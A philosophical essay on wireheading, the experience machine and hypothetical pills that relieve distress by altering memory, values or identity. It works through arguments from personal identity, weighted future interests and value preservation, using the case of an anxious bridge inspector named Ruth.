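# Wireheading, the experience machine and the pill that ends distress by changing who you are

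## What is being offered: the electrode, the machine and the pill

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, without the activities that normally bring pleasure. The idea goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s and soon passed into science fiction. Philosophers usually discuss it alongside the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences she likes while her body floats in a tank, and various imaginary drugs. The most troubling of these drugs would end a person's distress for good but alter her memory, values or character so much that she might no longer count as the same person.

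Most people who hear about the experience machine say they would not enter it. Philosophers have long used that refusal as evidence that pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life good. Psychologists have since asked whether people would really refuse, and why. The question also matters in medicine, because some treatments change a patient's mood or character. But the electrode, the machine and the pill differ considerably, and an argument that works against one may not apply to the others.

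### The electrode

James Olds, an American psychologist then at McGill University in Montreal, was sending quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat as it roamed an open enclosure. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). He and his colleague Peter Milner then put rats in a box with a lever that let each animal deliver the current to itself. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that the rats pressed the lever again and again for nothing more than a brief pulse to the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain. They pressed about as readily as animals do for natural rewards, so Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself,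 as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains.

In a later review, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported that with the current off, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, mostly because the pedal stood in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. A rewarding current raised the rate to 200 an hour or more, and 5,000 an hour was common when the electrode was towards the back of the hypothalamus. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To measure how much pain the rats would bear for the current, Olds placed an electrified grid between two levers, let the rat stimulate itself three times at one lever before it had to cross to the other, and raised the shock to its feet until it stopped crossing. Well-fed rats bore far more pain for the current than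 rats that had gone 24 hours without food bore for a meal.

Retellings tend to omit the less dramatic findings. In an early survey of 76 electrode sites, rats sought stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11, while it had no motivational effect at the other 29. Some rats also seemed to reach a point where they had had enough. One, whose electrode was farther forward in the brain, pressed the lever 1,000 times when it had access for an hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had access all day.

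A rat that presses a lever 2,000 times an hour plainly wants the next pulse, but the pressing doesn't show whether the pulse feels good. Doctors later put such electrodes into human patients, with mixed results. According to the wireheading entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, reward may be distinct from pleasure in people too, and a wire might only drive its user to carry on. Anyone who uses the electrode to test what matters in life therefore has to stipulate that it feels good.

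Larry Niven imagined people in the place of the rats in his novella "The Organleggers", which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Organlegging* dates to the January 1969 issue of *Galaxy*. It was reprinted in a collection that year under the title "Death by Ecstasy". In the opening, which AbeBooks' extract from *Death by Ecstasy* reprints, the police find a tenant dead and grinning in his armchair, with a small cylinder sticking out of the top of his head and a cord running from it to a wall socket. He has starved to death. Niven calls the cylinder a "droud" and the man a "current addict". People in the story think current addicts have only themselves to blame, since nobody gets a droud without knowing what it does. But the detective knew this man well and, according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), finds it so unlikely that his friend would choose such a death that he suspects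 murder.

The origin of the word "wirehead" is uncertain. Many people also credit the novella with the word, but one contributor to *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a message-board thread, traces it to William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) and says Niven first used it in *The Ringworld Engineers*, written in 1980. A message board is a weak source, however.

Niven's addict dies, which makes it easy to pity him and condemn his choice. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with his critic Bernard Williams, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined a safer case. His "electrode operator" works a few hours a week, enjoys good health and security, and spends the rest of his time using a switch to send current to various regions of his own brain. Smart was a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the happiness they produce, so he could not easily dismiss the case. He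 granted that the operator would be contented but hesitated to call him happy, because he thought that calling a man happy partly means approving of how he came to be contented. Smart's version is more useful for philosophy because the operator is safe, harms nobody and likes his life, so any remaining unease can only be about how little he does.

### The machine

An electrode gives its user pleasure, but no particular experience to enjoy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would supply the experiences too. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you thought and felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were actually floating in a tank. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, live through them believing they were real, and then come out for a few hours to choose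 the next two years. Nozick asked whether you would plug in.

Nozick thought not, and gave three reasons. People want to actually write a novel or make a friend, not just feel as if they had. They also care about what they are like, and someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel. Finally, the machine would confine them to a reality made by people, with no contact with anything deeper.

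Nozick returned to the case in *The Examined Life* (1989), in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes at length. The main change is that you now plug in for life. This removes one reason some people give for refusing the earlier offer, that surfacing every two years would be depressing, which is a complaint about too little pleasure. Nozick also states outright that you will not remember having entered, so knowing where a pleasure came from cannot spoil it, though the person in the 1974 tank already took everything for real. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy now run the machines instead of neuropsychologists.

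Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. A hedonist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves a life, but only because of the pleasure it causes. A fake prize would be just as good if the winner never found out, and so would a lifetime of undetected fakes, so a hedonist seems bound to recommend the machine.

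The fact that most reasonable people value reality for its own sake does not show that reality is good in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people value wealth, yet someone indifferent to wealth is not making a mistake. The better form of the argument is an inference to the best explanation, which holds that people refuse the machine because contact with reality really is good for them. This inference is weaker the more plausible the rival explanations are. If people refuse because they distrust machines or dislike any large change, their refusal is little evidence about well-being.

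(There is a second doctrine with a similar name. Psychological hedonism is a claim about motives, that people only ever pursue pleasure. A sincere refusal to plug in counts against that claim directly, with no further inference.)

Nozick made several stipulations about the machine. It never fails. Other people can use machines of their own, so nobody needs you to stay outside. There is a real world and we can know it. The life you would be leaving is of average pleasantness, since almost anyone would prefer the tank to a life of torture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that someone with chronic pain or depression might quite reasonably want to plug in. The stipulation about average pleasantness matters a great deal once the offer is a pill against distress. The people who might want such a pill do not have lives of average pleasantness, so a comfortable person's refusal of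 the machine is poor evidence about what they should do.

Nozick's second reason is that a body in a tank is nobody in particular. To address this, he added a "transformation machine", which could first make us into whatever sort of person we would like to be. He wrote that surely no one would use it to become as they wished and then climb into the experience machine. He concluded that something matters to us besides our experiences and what we are like.

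Forsberg and Skelton (2020), in *Achievement and Enhancement*, overstate Nozick's view when they take him to mean that we would be reluctant to use the transformation machine at all. The sentence in his main text is about using the two machines one after the other, and only a footnote reports that some people would not use the transformation machine at all. The reason he gives there is that someone who could use it indefinitely would have no limits left to strain against, though he concedes that a single use would leave the new person with plenty of obstacles. Forsberg and Skelton doubt that this worry about achievement applies widely, even to ordinary enhancement. In their example, a distracted physics student takes a drug that helps her concentrate, but she still has to study very hard to become a physicist.

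Nozick also stipulates that the machine makes us into whatever we would like to be so long as this is "compatible with our staying us". He assumed that the user survives the change, and the hardest version of the pill comes from dropping that assumption.

### The two pills

The experience pill comes from an experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. They wanted an offer without tanks or wires that people might distrust, so they described a drug that makes experience pleasant and leaves the taker in the real world, with her actual friends and job. But she gives up the match between her feelings and her circumstances. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it suits its object, as grief suits a death, and someone on a strong enough experience pill would feel cheerful at her brother's funeral.

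Suppose a doctor offers Ruth the identity-changing pill, which will end her anxiety for good but also change her. Ruth is fifty and has been anxious for as long as she can remember. She lies awake worrying about things that never happen, reads every contract twice, and rings her sister when a train is late. She inspects bridges for a living because, as a young woman, she could not bear to leave that work to other people. Depending on the version of the story, she may lose the memories that involve anxiety (most of them), stop caring about bridges, or become so carefree that her sister finds her hard to recognise.

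| Offer | What the taker loses | What the taker keeps | Who could refuse it and accept another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | Activity | Her real surroundings, little as she does in them | Someone who wants an eventful life, real or not, could enter the experience machine |
| Experience machine | Contact with the world | The experience of acting, loving and succeeding | Someone who wants real friends could take the experience pill |
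| Experience pill | The match between feeling and circumstance | Real people, real projects, her own values | Someone who wants feelings that fit the facts could take an identity-changing pill that leaves her calm but able to grieve |
| Identity-changing pill | Some part of the self: memory, values or character | Real people and real activity | Someone who wants to stay as she is could take the experience pill |

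The pill could make Ruth's feelings fit the world better than they do now. Much of her fear is about trains that turn out to be running late, and the fit would improve if the pill made her calm when there is nothing to fear but left her frightened when a bridge is about to fail. This explains the third row, which may look odd because a pill that changes who you are sounds like the more drastic of the two. If Ruth objects to the pill, it has to be on other grounds.

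Nozick's objections to the experience machine do not count against the pill. Two of them fail because Ruth would really do things after taking it, in a world that nobody built for her. His remaining objection, that a person in the tank is an indeterminate blob, also fails, at least as he put it, because Ruth would still have a definite character, though a different one.

### Good for Ruth, and still Ruth

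Suppose Ruth refuses the pill because she thinks a carefree inspector would miss cracks and people would die. That is a moral reason, because it concerns what she owes to others, and it could be decisive even if the pill would be wonderful for her. Prudential reasons concern what is good for oneself, and hedonism about well-being is a theory only about these. Nozick tried to remove the moral reasons by giving everyone else a machine too. They are harder to remove with a pill, because the taker stays among people who depend on her. Some moral reasons may also favour taking the pill, since Ruth's sister, for example, might be very glad of fewer phone calls.

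Whether the pill could be good for Ruth also depends on whether she still exists to enjoy it, and "the same person" can mean at least three things.

Numerical identity means being one and the same individual at two times, however much that individual has changed. Ruth is numerically identical with the girl in her school photographs, though they share almost no opinions. Her bank relies on this when it collects her mortgage payment the morning after she takes the pill. Numerical identity is usually understood as all or nothing, so the woman who wakes up is either Ruth or someone else. Philosophers disagree about whether a living body, a brain or the right kind of mind makes someone the same individual over time.

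Psychological continuity is the set of overlapping links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at one time and a person at another. Overlapping links can connect Ruth to her fourth birthday even though she no longer remembers it, because at ten she could remember it and at twenty she could remember being ten. Continuity comes in degrees, since the links can be many or few. It also depends on how quickly a person changes. Twenty years of ordinary life might leave Ruth as relaxed and as uninterested in bridges as the pill would, but most of the links from each year to the next would remain, whereas the pill would cut many of them in one night.

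Narrative identity is a person's sense of who they are, which comes from their life story, commitments and character. Ruth, for example, might see herself as the one who worries so that other people don't have to.

A person can lose one of these and keep the others. A mild version of the pill might remove Ruth's anxiety and change nothing else. She would keep her body, her memories and nearly all her beliefs, so she would have little reason to doubt that she had survived, but the story she has told about herself for forty years would no longer describe her. Another version might erase a decade of her memory but leave her watchful temperament unchanged. If she then relearned what happened in that decade from her diaries and her sister, she would have lost many of the links but kept her story more or less intact. So when Ruth refuses the pill by saying "I wouldn't be me any more", she could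 mean any of the three. Only if she means numerical identity is she claiming that someone else would get the relief.

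## The argument from personal identity: whether the one who benefits would be you

Suppose Ruth does mean that someone else would get the relief. Her argument against the pill would then go like this:

1. A benefit is good for Ruth only if she is there to receive it.
2. The woman who wakes up after the pill will not be Ruth.
3. So that woman's happiness gives Ruth no prudential reason to take the pill.

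If this replacement argument works, the pill ends Ruth's life and replaces her with someone more cheerful. Ruth might be glad for the other woman, as she might be for any stranger, but few people would give up their lives to make a stranger happier.

Ruth could make the more cautious claim that the pill would leave only a weak tie between her and the woman who wakes. On this view, she would survive and the happiness would be hers, but it would give her less reason to take the pill than if she stayed much the same. This weak-tie argument needs a reason to care less about one's own future when one will have changed a great deal, whereas the replacement argument needs a theory of what it takes to survive. Such a reason is harder to find than it sounds, since most people assume that next year's toothache matters to them simply because they will have it.

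### The king of China

Aristotle remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that everyone wishes good things for himself, but nobody would choose to have every good there is on condition of first becoming someone else. He does not explain in any detail what would count as becoming someone else, but he adds that a person seems to be, above all, the part of him that thinks. If so, a pill that calmed Ruth's nerves without affecting her reason would hardly make her a different person.

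In *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz imagined a man who suddenly becomes king of China, but only on condition that he forgets everything he has been, as if he were born anew. Leibniz thought this would be the same in practice as annihilating the man and creating a king of China in his place, so the man would have no reason to want it.

Leibniz believed that the man in this example survives. In his system no substance ever perishes, though it can become completely different, so the man's own soul sits on the throne. Leibniz was writing about immortality, and he wanted to show that endless existence without memory would be no use to anyone, because a soul that cannot remember what it was is not a fit subject for reward or punishment. The passage therefore supports an extreme form of the weak-tie argument, in which the man goes on existing but gains nothing.

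The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) changes the story to test whether the man's reluctance is about survival. On the simplest memory theories of identity, even a slight connection of memory is enough to make someone the same person, so Pruss lets the king remember one trivial thing from the hour before, a fly buzzing around. The offer is no more attractive, because the man has still lost everyone he loved. Pruss concludes that the reluctance comes from losing the connections that matter to him. A theorist who requires many memory links could answer that one is too few, and that the man has died after all.

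Pruss then gives the king a full set of memories copied from the man's exact duplicate on a duplicate Earth. The memories are not really his, and he has never met the people in them. Even so, much of the horror disappears. Pruss thinks the offer might become worthwhile if the man were lonely, pursued by creditors, or ill with a disease that only an empire could afford to cure. A memory theorist has to say that the man dies in this version too, and that a happy reign is therefore worth almost nothing to him. If Pruss's reaction is right, Ruth should worry less about whether the pill breaks a chain of memory and more about how much of her present life, such as her sister and her work, would still mean something to the woman who wakes.

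### "A kind of suicide"

Nozick wrote in 1974 that plugging in to the experience machine is "a kind of suicide". He meant that the user, an indeterminate blob in the tank, no longer has a character. He was not making the replacement argument, although the remark sounds like it. His user also comes out every two years, so the user must still be alive. The remark doesn't help Ruth, whose character would change but not disappear.

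In *The Experience Machine* (2016), Ben Bramble considered whether plugging in might literally kill you. The machine has to make its users forget that they plugged in, and this tampering might end one consciousness and start another. If it did, plugging in would bring you no pleasure, and hedonists would not have to recommend it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the worry as Bramble's own view, but he raised it as a possible defence of hedonism and then argued against it. If someone plugs you in while you are asleep, there is no decision for the machine to erase. Plugging you in that way still seems bad for you, so death by forgetting cannot explain why plugging in seems bad.

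Christopher Belshaw raised a more troublesome objection in 2014, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. An ordinary person would think it odd to find herself rushing up mountains and rivalling Proust as a novelist. To keep her from suspecting anything, the machine would have to erase much of what she knows about herself, and Belshaw doubted that she would survive such an invasive change. The same problem applies to Bramble's sleeper, who would be just as surprised to wake up as a great novelist.

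The encyclopedia answers that Nozick implicitly stipulated that the user survives, so worrying about survival breaks the rules of the thought experiment, as worrying about power cuts would. This is fair only if the user could survive, because Nozick cannot stipulate a contradiction. Belshaw suspected that you could not both remain yourself and find your own triumphs in the machine believable. The encyclopedia's answer works better for users with modest tastes, since an engineer who wants to experience being a slightly better engineer would need to forget very little.

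Nobody can stipulate an answer for Ruth, because whether she would survive is exactly what she wants to know. DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, sorts the main theories of numerical identity, and Ruth does well on most of them:

- On the biological approach, which DeGrazia favours, a person lasts as long as the living human organism does. Ruth survives any pill that doesn't kill her body.
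- Some psychological theorists think a person lasts as long as a basic mental capacity, such as the capacity for consciousness. Ruth survives on this view too, even with total amnesia.
- Other psychological theorists require continuity in the contents of the mind: memories, intentions, beliefs and traits. Only on this view could the pill end her existence.

If the pill merely calmed Ruth, even content theorists would have no reason to say that she had died. DeGrazia points out that someone who takes a drug to improve her mood or intellect will remember her life before it and keep most of her intentions and attitudes. He thinks no serious theory of identity would count her as a new individual. The replacement argument therefore applies only to a pill that wipes out nearly all of a person's memories, intentions and attitudes, and only if a content theory is true.

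### The Cure

The English philosopher Derek Parfit argued that survival matters less than people think. McMahan retells Parfit's main example, called Division, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. A man's body is dying. He is one of identical triplets, and his two brothers have lost their cerebral hemispheres but still have working bodies. A surgeon transplants one of the man's hemispheres into each brother. A person can survive the loss of one hemisphere, so if the surgeon did only one transplant, the man would presumably wake up in that brother's body. After both transplants, two people wake up. They are different people, so the man cannot be both of them, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other.

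Parfit concluded that the man ceases to exist but that most of what mattered to him in continuing to exist remains. If so, the first premise of the replacement argument is false, because the man has reason to care about the happiness of two people who are not him. Parfit thought that psychological connection and continuity make this concern rational, and he noticed that they come in degrees, whereas identity is all or nothing. It can therefore be rational, as the weak-tie argument requires, to care more about the parts of your future that are closely linked to you now than about the rest.

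Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher, accepts most of this but disagrees with Parfit about what the ties are. Parfit counted links between mental states whatever their cause, so being replaced by a perfect replica would be as good as surviving. McMahan requires the same brain tissue to keep functioning. He also thinks that a continuing capacity for consciousness is itself a tie, even when every memory and trait has gone.

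McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) contains the closest case in the literature to the identity-changing pill. In it, you are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years, without pain or disability. A treatment reliably cures it but causes total amnesia for your past and a radical change of personality. People who take it almost always go on to live long and happy lives, guided by desires and values profoundly different from their old ones. You could expect to live about sixty more years. McMahan stipulates that those years, taken alone, would be better than your entire life without the treatment, including the twenty years you have already had.

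McMahan predicts that most readers will doubt the wisdom of taking the Cure and that many will be deeply opposed. Some readers, though, will simply want the sixty years. On his theory, the patient survives because the same brain goes on supporting consciousness, so fear of death cannot explain the reluctance. His explanation is that the future on offer is "too much like someone else's future". The patient would become a stranger to her present self, so she cannot think of the good things in that future as fully hers.

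McMahan finds further support in the case of a late-term fetus, which has a whole lifetime of good ahead of it, more than any adult stands to lose. Yet he thinks most people do not regard its death as a terrible tragedy for the fetus itself. Weak ties would explain this, because a fetus has almost no psychological links to the adult it would become. McMahan admits some circularity, since he also uses the claim about ties to defend the belief about fetuses, but he thinks the two can reinforce each other. The comparison gives no support to the claim for readers who do consider the death of a fetus a tragedy for the fetus.

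### How weak the tie has to be

McMahan calculates how much a future event should matter to you now by multiplying the value it will have for you when it happens by a number between 0 and 1 that represents the strength of the ties between you now and you then.

In a simplified Cure, every year is equally good with or without treatment. Refusing gives the patient five years at full weight. Accepting gives her sixty years, each multiplied by some weight *w*. She should refuse only if

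60*w* < 5, which means *w* < 1/12.

So refusing makes sense only if the patient cares about a year of the later life less than a twelfth as much as a year of her present one. If the weight is 1/20, the sixty years are worth three present years to her and she should refuse. If it is 1/10, they are worth six and she should accept. Anyone who refuses because the tie to her later self is weak is therefore treating that self almost as a stranger.

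(Ties also weaken in ordinary life, so strictly the five untreated years should not get full weight either, and *w* is an average over sixty years. This changes little. If the untreated years had a weight of 0.9, the threshold would fall from about 0.083 to 0.075.)

Ruth is not dying, which makes refusal much easier to justify. Suppose she has thirty years left either way. On a scale where 0 is a year no better than not being alive, suppose a year of her present life is worth 6 and a calm year would be worth 9. She should refuse if 9*w* is less than 6, which is true for any weight *w* below 2/3. So a fairly mild sense that the calm woman would not quite be her could reasonably be enough for her to refuse.

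The sum changes completely for someone whose life is worse than nothing.

| Case | Value of refusing | Value after treatment, before the discount | Refusal is better if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simplified Cure | 5 good years | 60 good years | Below 1/12 |
| Ruth | 6 a year | 9 a year | Below 2/3 |
| Someone in torment | −4 a year | 9 a year | Never |

For the person in torment, taking the pill is worth 9*w* a year, which is between 0 and 9 and so always better than −4. Even if the weight is 0, so that taking the pill is no better for her than dying, she still avoids something bad. The discount applies only to what happens after the pill, and she can count the prevention of her distress in full because that distress would have been entirely hers.

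A life has to be very bad to fall below zero, and severe distress alone is not enough. Many severely distressed people have children, friends or work that make their lives worth living overall, and for them some low enough weight would justify refusal. The sum also compares only two options, and a treatment that eased the distress but left the rest of the person alone might be better than both. Because the sum covers only prudence, it does not rule out refusing out of loyalty to what one values now.

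McMahan's rule has an uncomfortable consequence when life after the pill is also bad. Suppose a year without the pill is worth −4 and a year with it −10, but the pill changes the person so much that the years after it get a weight of only 0.2. Each of those years then counts as −2, so the rule implies that she should take a pill that more than doubles her misery. Under the rule, she could improve her prospects by changing enough before her worst suffering begins.

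### Torture after forgetting

Smart's co-author Bernard Williams had already described a case that explains the unease. *The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) begins with an operation that seems to make two people, A and B, exchange bodies. Before the operation, scientists tell A that they will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. As deRosset (2025) sets out the argument, A should hope that the person with B's body gets the money. It is rational for A to hope this for his own sake only if he will be that person, so A seems to go where his mind goes.

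A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the same case to anxiety. A is anxious and hopes the operation will help. Afterwards, someone asks the person with A's body whether he feels relieved, and he replies that he has never been anxious. The person with B's body reports sadly that the operation did nothing for him, so no one feels relieved. Something similar could happen to Ruth if the pill erased her memory of having been anxious. The woman who woke would be calm but would not know that she had escaped anxiety.

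Williams then told a story that seems different. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that he will first make you forget this announcement. University of Notre Dame's *Williams on expectations and the self* quotes this opening. Forgetting the warning is no comfort, since people can suffer dreadfully without having expected it. Next he says that you will forget everything, and finally that you will have someone else's memories and character. Each addition seems to give you one more thing to dread, and it never seems sensible to stop dreading the torture.

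Ninan (2021) explains in *Williams on the Self and the Future* that Williams claimed imagining the case from the inside supports the view that you go where your body goes, while imagining the same case from the outside supports the view that you go where your mind goes.

If you would be right to fear pain that follows a complete wipe, it is hard to see why you should not also look forward to pleasure that follows one. The woman who wakes after Ruth's pill would then be close enough to Ruth for her happiness to count, perhaps in full. Williams himself rejected intermediate weights. According to Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023), he held that a person's continued existence is all or nothing. He argued for this by asking what we could fear in an in-between case, since it is difficult to say what it would be like to fear a pain that will be only partly yours.

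McMahan agrees that the fear is rational, and he counts continuity of consciousness as a tie partly for that reason. But he denies that pleasures and pains count equally here. He thinks this tie alone supports concern about extreme suffering in the immediate future, but only much weaker concern, if any, about benefits, particularly distant ones. Part of the difference may be size, since even a heavily discounted agony is worth fearing. But the rule in *The Ethics of Killing* applies the same multiplier to good and bad events, and sixty happy years are a large good. A fairer test would compare an hour of agony straight after the wipe with an hour of bliss straight after it. Anyone who dreads the agony but is indifferent to the bliss either has made a mistake or needs separate rules for harms and benefits.

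The fear of torture could itself be a mistake, because people who imagine a pain from the inside may automatically cast themselves as the sufferer, whoever the sufferer would really be. Some philosophers do deny that the original person would still exist. McMahan quotes Michael Lockwood, who thought that wiping and reprogramming a brain would disrupt its organisation too radically for the person to survive. But imagination can equally mislead people about the Cure, where they picture a stranger from the outside and feel no attachment to her. It would be arbitrary to trust their reluctance to take the Cure and dismiss their fear of torture. Most people have both reactions, which together suggest a weight above zero even for a complete wipe. Ruth's pill, in most versions, would cut far fewer links.

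### Growing up

Growing up is also a problem for the weak-tie argument. At eight, Ruth may have cared mostly about ponies and her best friend, and she had little in common with the woman who now inspects bridges. If weak ties reduce one's reasons to care about one's future, the girl had little prudential reason to want most of the life she has had, yet she would have been foolish to take a pill that kept her eight for ever.

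McMahan raises this objection himself. He replies that people usually improve through their own efforts, and that these efforts create new links even as old ones disappear. If someone wants to overcome an obsession and does, the desire and its fulfilment connect her earlier self to her later one. He thinks such a life can have a deeper unity than the life of someone who never changes.

This reply supports the case for the pill more than he may have intended. Suppose Ruth has wanted to be calmer for twenty years and takes the pill after months of thought. The calm woman who remembers all this has what Ruth wanted, and the link between the wish and its fulfilment is the kind McMahan values. That link would be missing if someone had slipped the pill into Ruth's tea, or if the pill had made her forget that she ever wanted to change.

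Speed also matters, because gradual change preserves the overlapping links. Ruth could take the same drug in tiny daily doses for twenty years and end up exactly as carefree as the overnight pill would have made her. Anyone who cares about overlapping links has a reason to prefer the slow drug. But the woman at the end would have no more in common with Ruth at fifty than the woman produced by the overnight pill, so a defender of the weak-tie argument who cares only about direct links should have the same doubts about both. Those doubts would also apply to ordinary ageing.

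### Whether the self is worth protecting

Some people draw a more radical lesson from Parfit. If a person is only a series of linked experiences, they may wonder why Ruth should protect the links at all. *The Ethics of Killing* quotes Parfit's remark that it can become more plausible, when thinking morally, to "focus less upon the person" and more on the experiences themselves. On that view, calm experiences would replace anxious ones, and it would hardly matter whose they were.

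McMahan applies the remark to a creature that is close to a pure case of wireheading. It has a working pleasure centre and feels intense pleasure, but it has no beliefs or plans and cannot remember what happened a few seconds ago. McMahan thinks there would be almost no reason, for the creature's own sake, to keep it alive. If it died and another like it began to exist, the pleasures would continue and little would be lost. He makes a similar but weaker claim about people such as Clive Wearing, a musician who could not remember anything for more than a minute or so after an infection in 1985. He believes such people have far less basis for concern about their own futures.

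Ruth, by contrast, has fifty years of memories, a sister, a profession and many intentions. Parfit denied that there was anything deeper than such links, but he thought the links were what mattered, so he gave her no reason to throw them away. If she decided that it makes no difference whose experiences are whose, she would lose her special reason to take the pill as well as her special reason to refuse it, because her own anxiety would matter no more than anyone else's. If the money for the pill could relieve two equally anxious strangers, she ought to spend it on them.

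### Authenticity

Ruth can give up both arguments and still feel that the pill would betray who she is. Her complaint would then be about narrative identity. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics warned, in a passage DeGrazia quotes, that people who use biotechnology to become better, or to like themselves better, risk "turning into someone else" and confounding an identity acquired through natural gifts and genuinely lived experience. The bioethicist Carl Elliott had similar concerns about drugs that change a personality. Both suggested that such a change might be inauthentic, a failure to be true to oneself.

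DeGrazia suspects that much of this worry comes from using "identity" in two senses. A drug may alter a person's identity in the sense of her idea of who she is. We can safely assume that altering someone's identity is a serious matter if it means destroying her and putting another individual in her place. But because these claims use "identity" differently, together they don't show that taking the drug is a serious matter.

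The Council could avoid the confusion by talking about narrative identity throughout. DeGrazia then asks what is wrong with changing a person's self-conception if she freely agrees to it. One answer is that nobody should change certain core traits. He considers the likeliest candidates, including personality, intelligence and "internal psychological style", such as being worried or confident, and finds no good reason to treat any of them as off limits. Psychotherapists routinely try to change a patient's psychological style, and people generally applaud someone who works at being less cynical or less painfully shy. Which traits people in fact treat as essential to the self is a separate question for experiments.

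One of DeGrazia's examples, Chris, resembles Ruth. Chris has spent years in psychotherapy and wants to be more outgoing, less anxious and less prone to second-guess his decisions. He hopes an antidepressant will do what therapy has not. DeGrazia sees nothing inauthentic in this, because Chris is shaping himself according to his own idea of how he wants to live. Authenticity can even be a reason to take a drug, since some patients who came off Prozac after several months said they had felt fully like themselves only while taking it.

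It is a good reply to the Council, but it covers fewer cases than it may seem to. DeGrazia was writing about realistic drugs. He concedes that extreme changes of personality could cause trouble in a person's relationships, and that psychological changes that cut someone off from reality would be a problem. A pill could also change Ruth in ways she did not foresee when she agreed to take it. She might ask for calm and find that she had also stopped caring about bridges, and it would be hard to call her the author of that change.

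But if Ruth remembered her old life, she could at least make the change part of her life story, as people do with a divorce or a religious conversion. She might think of herself as someone who worried for fifty years and then decided that was enough. If the pill erased those years, she would not remember deciding anything, and her sister would have to tell her that she had asked for it.

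## The argument from present values: why someone would refuse to be changed

Ruth could be certain of surviving the pill and still turn it down. Suppose the pill preserves her memory and most of her psychological continuity, and changes only how much she cares about things. She would be happy, and she would remember every bridge she had inspected and every late-night call to her sister, but none of it would matter much to her.

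Ruth has to decide with the values she has now. By those values, a future in which she no longer cares about bridges or her sister is a poor one, however cheerful she would be in it. Value preservation means refusing a change to one's values because the outcome would be worse by one's current values. Unlike in the arguments from identity, Ruth can accept that the happiness would be fully hers and still think it is not worth losing what she cares about now.

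### Gandhi's pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, once heard the futurist Greg Stock argue that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real joy. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but he wouldn't take them. Stock said they would be so much more fun that actual research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said that was why he would make sure never to take one. Stock was surprised by this answer, which Yudkowsky hadn't expected.

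Yudkowsky argues that happiness can result from an action without being the only reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, one result is less pain, but that need not be his main reason for taking it. Someone who thinks people want only happiness has to show that nothing else counts in any decision, which is much harder than showing that happiness usually counts. Yudkowsky also doesn't value discoveries that nobody enjoys, just as he would not value beautiful pictures on a screen in a locked room that no one ever entered. For him, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it, and the pill provides only the joy.

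A hedonist can agree that this is what Yudkowsky wants and still think he would be better off taking the pill, since people often want things that make their lives worse. The story shows that a person can coherently aim at something other than her own happiness. That is enough for value preservation to explain why she would refuse the pill, but it doesn't settle whether refusing is good for her.

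Stock's pill would give a scientist a feeling without changing what she wants, but the pill in Yudkowsky's better-known example would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he knows that he would then kill people, and he does not want people to die. Promising him that he would have no regrets afterwards would not change his mind, since a Gandhi who kills without regret is what he wants to prevent.

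The Gandhi example is persuasive partly because the pill would lead him to harm other people. That gives him an overwhelming moral reason to refuse it, so we can learn little from his case about whether a person has prudential reasons to keep her values. We need an example in which the pill harms nobody else to test that.

### Arneson's pill

The American philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to particular friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would instantly remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Because these things are easy to get, the pill would raise the total satisfaction of his desires over his lifetime. We can suppose that Sam and the others receive similar pills, so that nobody misses him.

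The example is awkward for hedonists if the new life is also more pleasant, but it is a bigger problem for people who think well-being consists in getting what one wants. In its simplest form, their theory adds up satisfied desires without regard to which desires they are. It therefore implies that Arneson should give up everything he now wishes for, even though the theory seems to give weight to his own wishes.

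The political philosopher John Rawls complained that theories of this kind treat us as "bare persons", ready to "abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever that promises greater satisfaction. On such a theory, Arneson's love for Sam matters only for the satisfaction it brings, so any other desire that brought as much could replace it. The pill replaces only his desires, whereas the replacement argument is about replacing the person.

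One response is that it is good to satisfy the desires people have, but not good to create new desires to satisfy them. Philosophers call this a preference-affecting view. It implies that Arneson loses his life with Sam if he takes the pill, and that no number of enjoyable sermons can make up for the loss.

Arneson will crave sermons only if he takes the pill. If he refuses, he will never miss them, so he has not neglected any future wish of his own. His refusal therefore differs from the mistake of a young smoker who ignores his future, because the smoker will want working lungs at sixty whether or not he thinks about it now.

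That answers the smoker comparison well, but the view has problems. On this view, a bored man with few desires would have no reason to develop an interest in music unless he already wanted a fuller life. The view also has to count unsatisfied new desires against a pill, or it would permit one that filled Arneson with hopeless longings. A more moderate version gives some weight to satisfying new desires, but less than to satisfying present ones. It would let Arneson take the pill for an enormous gain but not for a slight one.

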